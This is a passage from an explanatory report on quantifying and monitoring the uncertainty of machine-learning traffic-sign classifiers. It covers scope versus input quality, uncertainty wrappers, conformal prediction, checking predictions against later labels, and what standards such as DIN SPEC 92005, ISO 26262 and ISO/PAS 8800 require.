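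The objection does bring back the risk of counting errors twice. Suppose fog causes a 10% error rate, and a separate model of input quality estimates this correctly. If the developers also used fog to calibrate SCUE, it may estimate another 10% for the same errors. Treating these as separate risks gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, almost twice the actual rate. Developers could instead calibrate SCUE on the share of out-of-scope pictures in each batch, though this would still only work for the kinds of picture they collected.

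Heavy blur seems to be both a quality problem and a scope problem. Working with the same German signs, Farhad and colleagues treat fog, frost and blur as out of scope, while Groß and colleagues treat haze, rain and motion blur as poor quality within the scope. Either choice is legitimate, but anyone making a safety argument has to count each picture exactly once.

Whether developers treat an input as in scope or out of scope can change the calculated failure probability. Suppose 0.1% of stop sign pictures are so blurred that the classifier misses 40% of the signs in them. If these pictures are in scope, they add 0.0004 to the failure probability. If they are out of scope and nothing detects them, they add 0.001, because the calculation assumes that the classifier always fails on out-of-scope inputs. If a sharpness check detects 80% of them, they add 0.0002. Developers can measure this detection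 rate because they know what blur looks like and can produce examples.

The worst outcome is that neither the testers nor the team building the scope monitor accounts for certain failures. For example, the testers might exclude blurred pictures as out of scope while the monitor team treats blur as a quality problem.

### Testing and uncertainty wrappers

Statistical testing measures the average error rate inside the scope. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, call it naive to use this average as the uncertainty of every output, and say that the average accounts only for model fit. If the test pictures include realistic rain, the average does include errors caused by rain, but it is too high for a clear picture and too low for a rainy one.

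An uncertainty wrapper gives each output its own estimate. It is a separate component that treats the classifier as a black box and can use information that the classifier does not have, such as a rain sensor. It works as follows:

1. A quality model measures factors that affect errors, such as rainfall, darkness or the distance to the sign.
2. Developers train a decision tree to divide in-scope inputs into groups with different error rates. The tree might first separate wet from dry conditions, then near signs from distant ones.
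3. They count the classifier's errors in each group on new, representative data. From this count they compute an upper limit u on the group's error rate at a chosen confidence level.
4. A scope model estimates the probability s that the system is outside its scope. It can check fixed limits, such as national borders, or measure how similar current inputs are to the development data.
5. The wrapper combines u and s into one estimate.

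If every output outside the scope counts as wrong, the combined estimate is u(1 − s) + s. This is the bound from the stop sign example, applied to a single input.

Kläs and Jöckel illustrate this in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* with a classifier that reports a speed limit of 50. At a location in Germany, the uncertainty is below 0.2% in dry weather, with 99.99% confidence, and below 1.7% with 7 millimetres of rain per hour. In New York, the upper limit is 100%. Groß and colleagues explain in their work on vehicle platoons that an uncertainty of 100% means we do not know whether the output is wrong, so the classifier could still be right in New York.

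The scope estimate can easily make up most of the result. If a similarity measure could only show that s is at most 1%, the estimate for dry weather would rise from 0.2% to about 1.2%. Developers could in principle get s from a statistical distance such as SafeML's, but they would have to convert that distance into a reliable probability of being out of scope, and nobody has shown how to do that for unknown kinds of input.

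Setting a low limit on u also takes a lot of data. Claiming with 99.99% confidence that a group's error rate is below 0.2% takes about 4,600 independent pictures from that group, with no errors. In their 2023 study, Groß and colleagues required at least 200 pictures per group and used 99.9% confidence. At that confidence, 200 pictures with no errors justify a limit of only 3.4%.

Their pictures were not independent, either. They made 28 versions of each series and used ten pictures from each, giving 280 pictures of the same physical sign. A group of 200 pictures could in principle show only one sign, so the true confidence may be lower than 99.9%.

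With that caveat, the results are encouraging. Groß and colleagues extended the wrapper with information from earlier pictures in the series, such as how many of them agree with the current majority vote. This version gave an uncertainty of 0.72% for 65.9% of cases. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise). It fell from 0.066 for the basic wrapper to 0.036, and majority voting alone accounted for about half of the improvement.

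The study also tested a simpler way to combine pictures by multiplying their uncertainties. Three pictures with an uncertainty of 10% each would have a combined uncertainty of 0.1%. The resulting uncertainty estimates were far too low, because the pictures in a series share causes of error such as haze or a dirty lens.

One drawback of decision trees is that a tiny change in an input can move it into a different group. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* gives the example of a pedestrian whose distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. The study found that random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising way to smooth such jumps, but they are harder to interpret and slower to run.

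The evidence for wrappers mostly concerns input quality. Groß and colleagues left out the scope model because all their data were in scope. Jöckel and colleagues did the same when they applied wrappers to classifying blood cells. Neither study tested how well the combined estimate works when a system leaves its scope.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction handles uncertainty by returning a set of possible classes instead of just one. For a sign classifier, developers could use it like this:

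1. They take 999 labelled pictures that the classifier was not trained on. For each, they compute one minus the softmax probability of the correct class.
2. They sort these scores and use the 950th smallest as a threshold.
3. For a new picture, the system computes the same score for every class and returns all classes whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.9, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 10%. The set might contain only "stop" for a clear picture, and both "speed limit 30" and "speed limit 80" for a blurred one.

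The set contains the correct class with a probability of at least 95%. *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, gives the general result that, for a permitted error rate α and n calibration pictures, the probability is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The upper limit requires that no scores are tied. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, though the sets may then be too large to be useful.

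The proof depends on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration pictures and the new picture is equally likely. The new picture's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 95% probability of being among the 950 smallest.

Outside the scope, this assumption usually fails. If a sign belongs to a class the model doesn't know, no prediction set can contain the correct class, so the probability that the set contains it falls from 95% to zero. Conformal prediction therefore needs a separate method to detect when the system has left its scope.

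Inside the scope, the 95% is an average over all pictures. If 10% of pictures are foggy, the method could be right for 70% of these and 97.8% of the others and still meet the guarantee. Developers can calibrate foggy pictures separately, but only if they have enough of them and can reliably recognize fog. Jöckel and colleagues see the main advantage of conformal prediction in applications that can use a set of answers. They prefer a wrapper when the system needs one answer and the probability that it is wrong.

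### Checking outputs against later labels

If the correct answers become known later, developers can measure the error rate directly. This measurement covers all three sources of uncertainty, including concept drift. The staff corrections in Eindhoven served a similar purpose.

Suppose a classifier normally misreads 0.5% of signs, and people label a random sample of 1,000 pictures each month, so they expect five errors. If they raise an alarm at 11 or more errors, a false alarm occurs in about 1.4% of months. In the first month, the check has a 99% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate to 2%, but only a 42% chance of detecting a rise to 1%.

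Detecting a change in a smaller error rate requires more labels. A sample of 1,000 stop signs would be nearly useless for noticing that the share of missed signs has doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%, since the expected number of misses rises only from two to four. With 10,000 stop signs, it rises from 20 to 40. An alarm triggered by 31 or more misses would detect the doubling about 94% of the time, again with a false alarm rate of about 1.4%.

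The sample has to be random. If people label only pictures that a scope monitor has flagged, they will rarely see errors on familiar pictures, and the measured error rate will not represent normal use. It makes sense to label the flagged pictures too, but developers should analyse them separately.

A car might get some labels automatically by comparing its classification of a sign from far away with its classification close up, when the sign fills more of the picture. But if the sign belongs to a class the model wasn't trained to recognize, both classifications will be wrong. A map of traffic signs could reveal such errors if the map is up to date.

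Labels arrive too late to prevent the errors they reveal. Developers can still use them to limit how long a problem lasts, by retraining the model or restricting its use. Kläs also mentions combining several models trained on data from different periods as a response to drift. An input monitor can sometimes give an earlier warning, so it complements checking predictions against labels.

### What standards ask for

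DIN SPEC 92005, published by the German standards body DIN (2024), covers uncertainty quantification in machine learning. A consortium wrote it as a specification, which requires less consensus than a full DIN standard. *SafeAI-Kit*, by Eisl, Bernhardt and colleagues, describes the specification's core as a set of requirements and recommendations on the sources of uncertainty, the factors that influence it, statistical confidence, calibration, overconfidence, interpretability and integration into the wider system.

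The specification treats out-of-distribution detection as one of several applications of uncertainty quantification, which fits the argument that scope is only part of the problem. It cites SafeML, but none of the 12 headings in its requirements chapter names a particular method. An annex uses an uncertainty wrapper for traffic sign recognition. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, the consortium's deputy chairman was Michael Kläs, who helped develop these wrappers. Their inclusion is therefore not independent evidence that they work.

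General safety standards start from the whole system. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sets target failure rates for safety functions such as collision avoidance. Kläs and colleagues point out that existing standards set no such targets for software because software fails systematically, meaning that the same input in the same state always gives the same output. They argue that machine learning components should have numerical targets anyway, since some faults will remain and testing can estimate how often they cause failures.

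ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles. But a classifier can misread a sign even when the hardware and the program work as designed. A separate standard, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers such hazards, including those from unknown scenarios. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), Tambon, Laberge and colleagues found that ISO 26262 did not address the special features of machine learning and that SOTIF had no strict criteria for out-of-distribution inputs.

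ISO later published SOTIF as a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022, and a specification on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in 2024. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 give a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their AI system is safe enough. The stop sign calculation could form part of such an argument.

The level of safety that ISO 26262 requires depends partly on how often a dangerous situation occurs. The standard also forbids developers from lowering that level by splitting one common situation into many rare ones. Groß and colleagues cite this clause in their work on platoons. It matters for monitors with adjustable thresholds, such as a SCUE limit that is stricter near schools. Such a monitor may accept more uncertainty where an error would do less harm, but not merely because its developers have defined each situation more narrowly.
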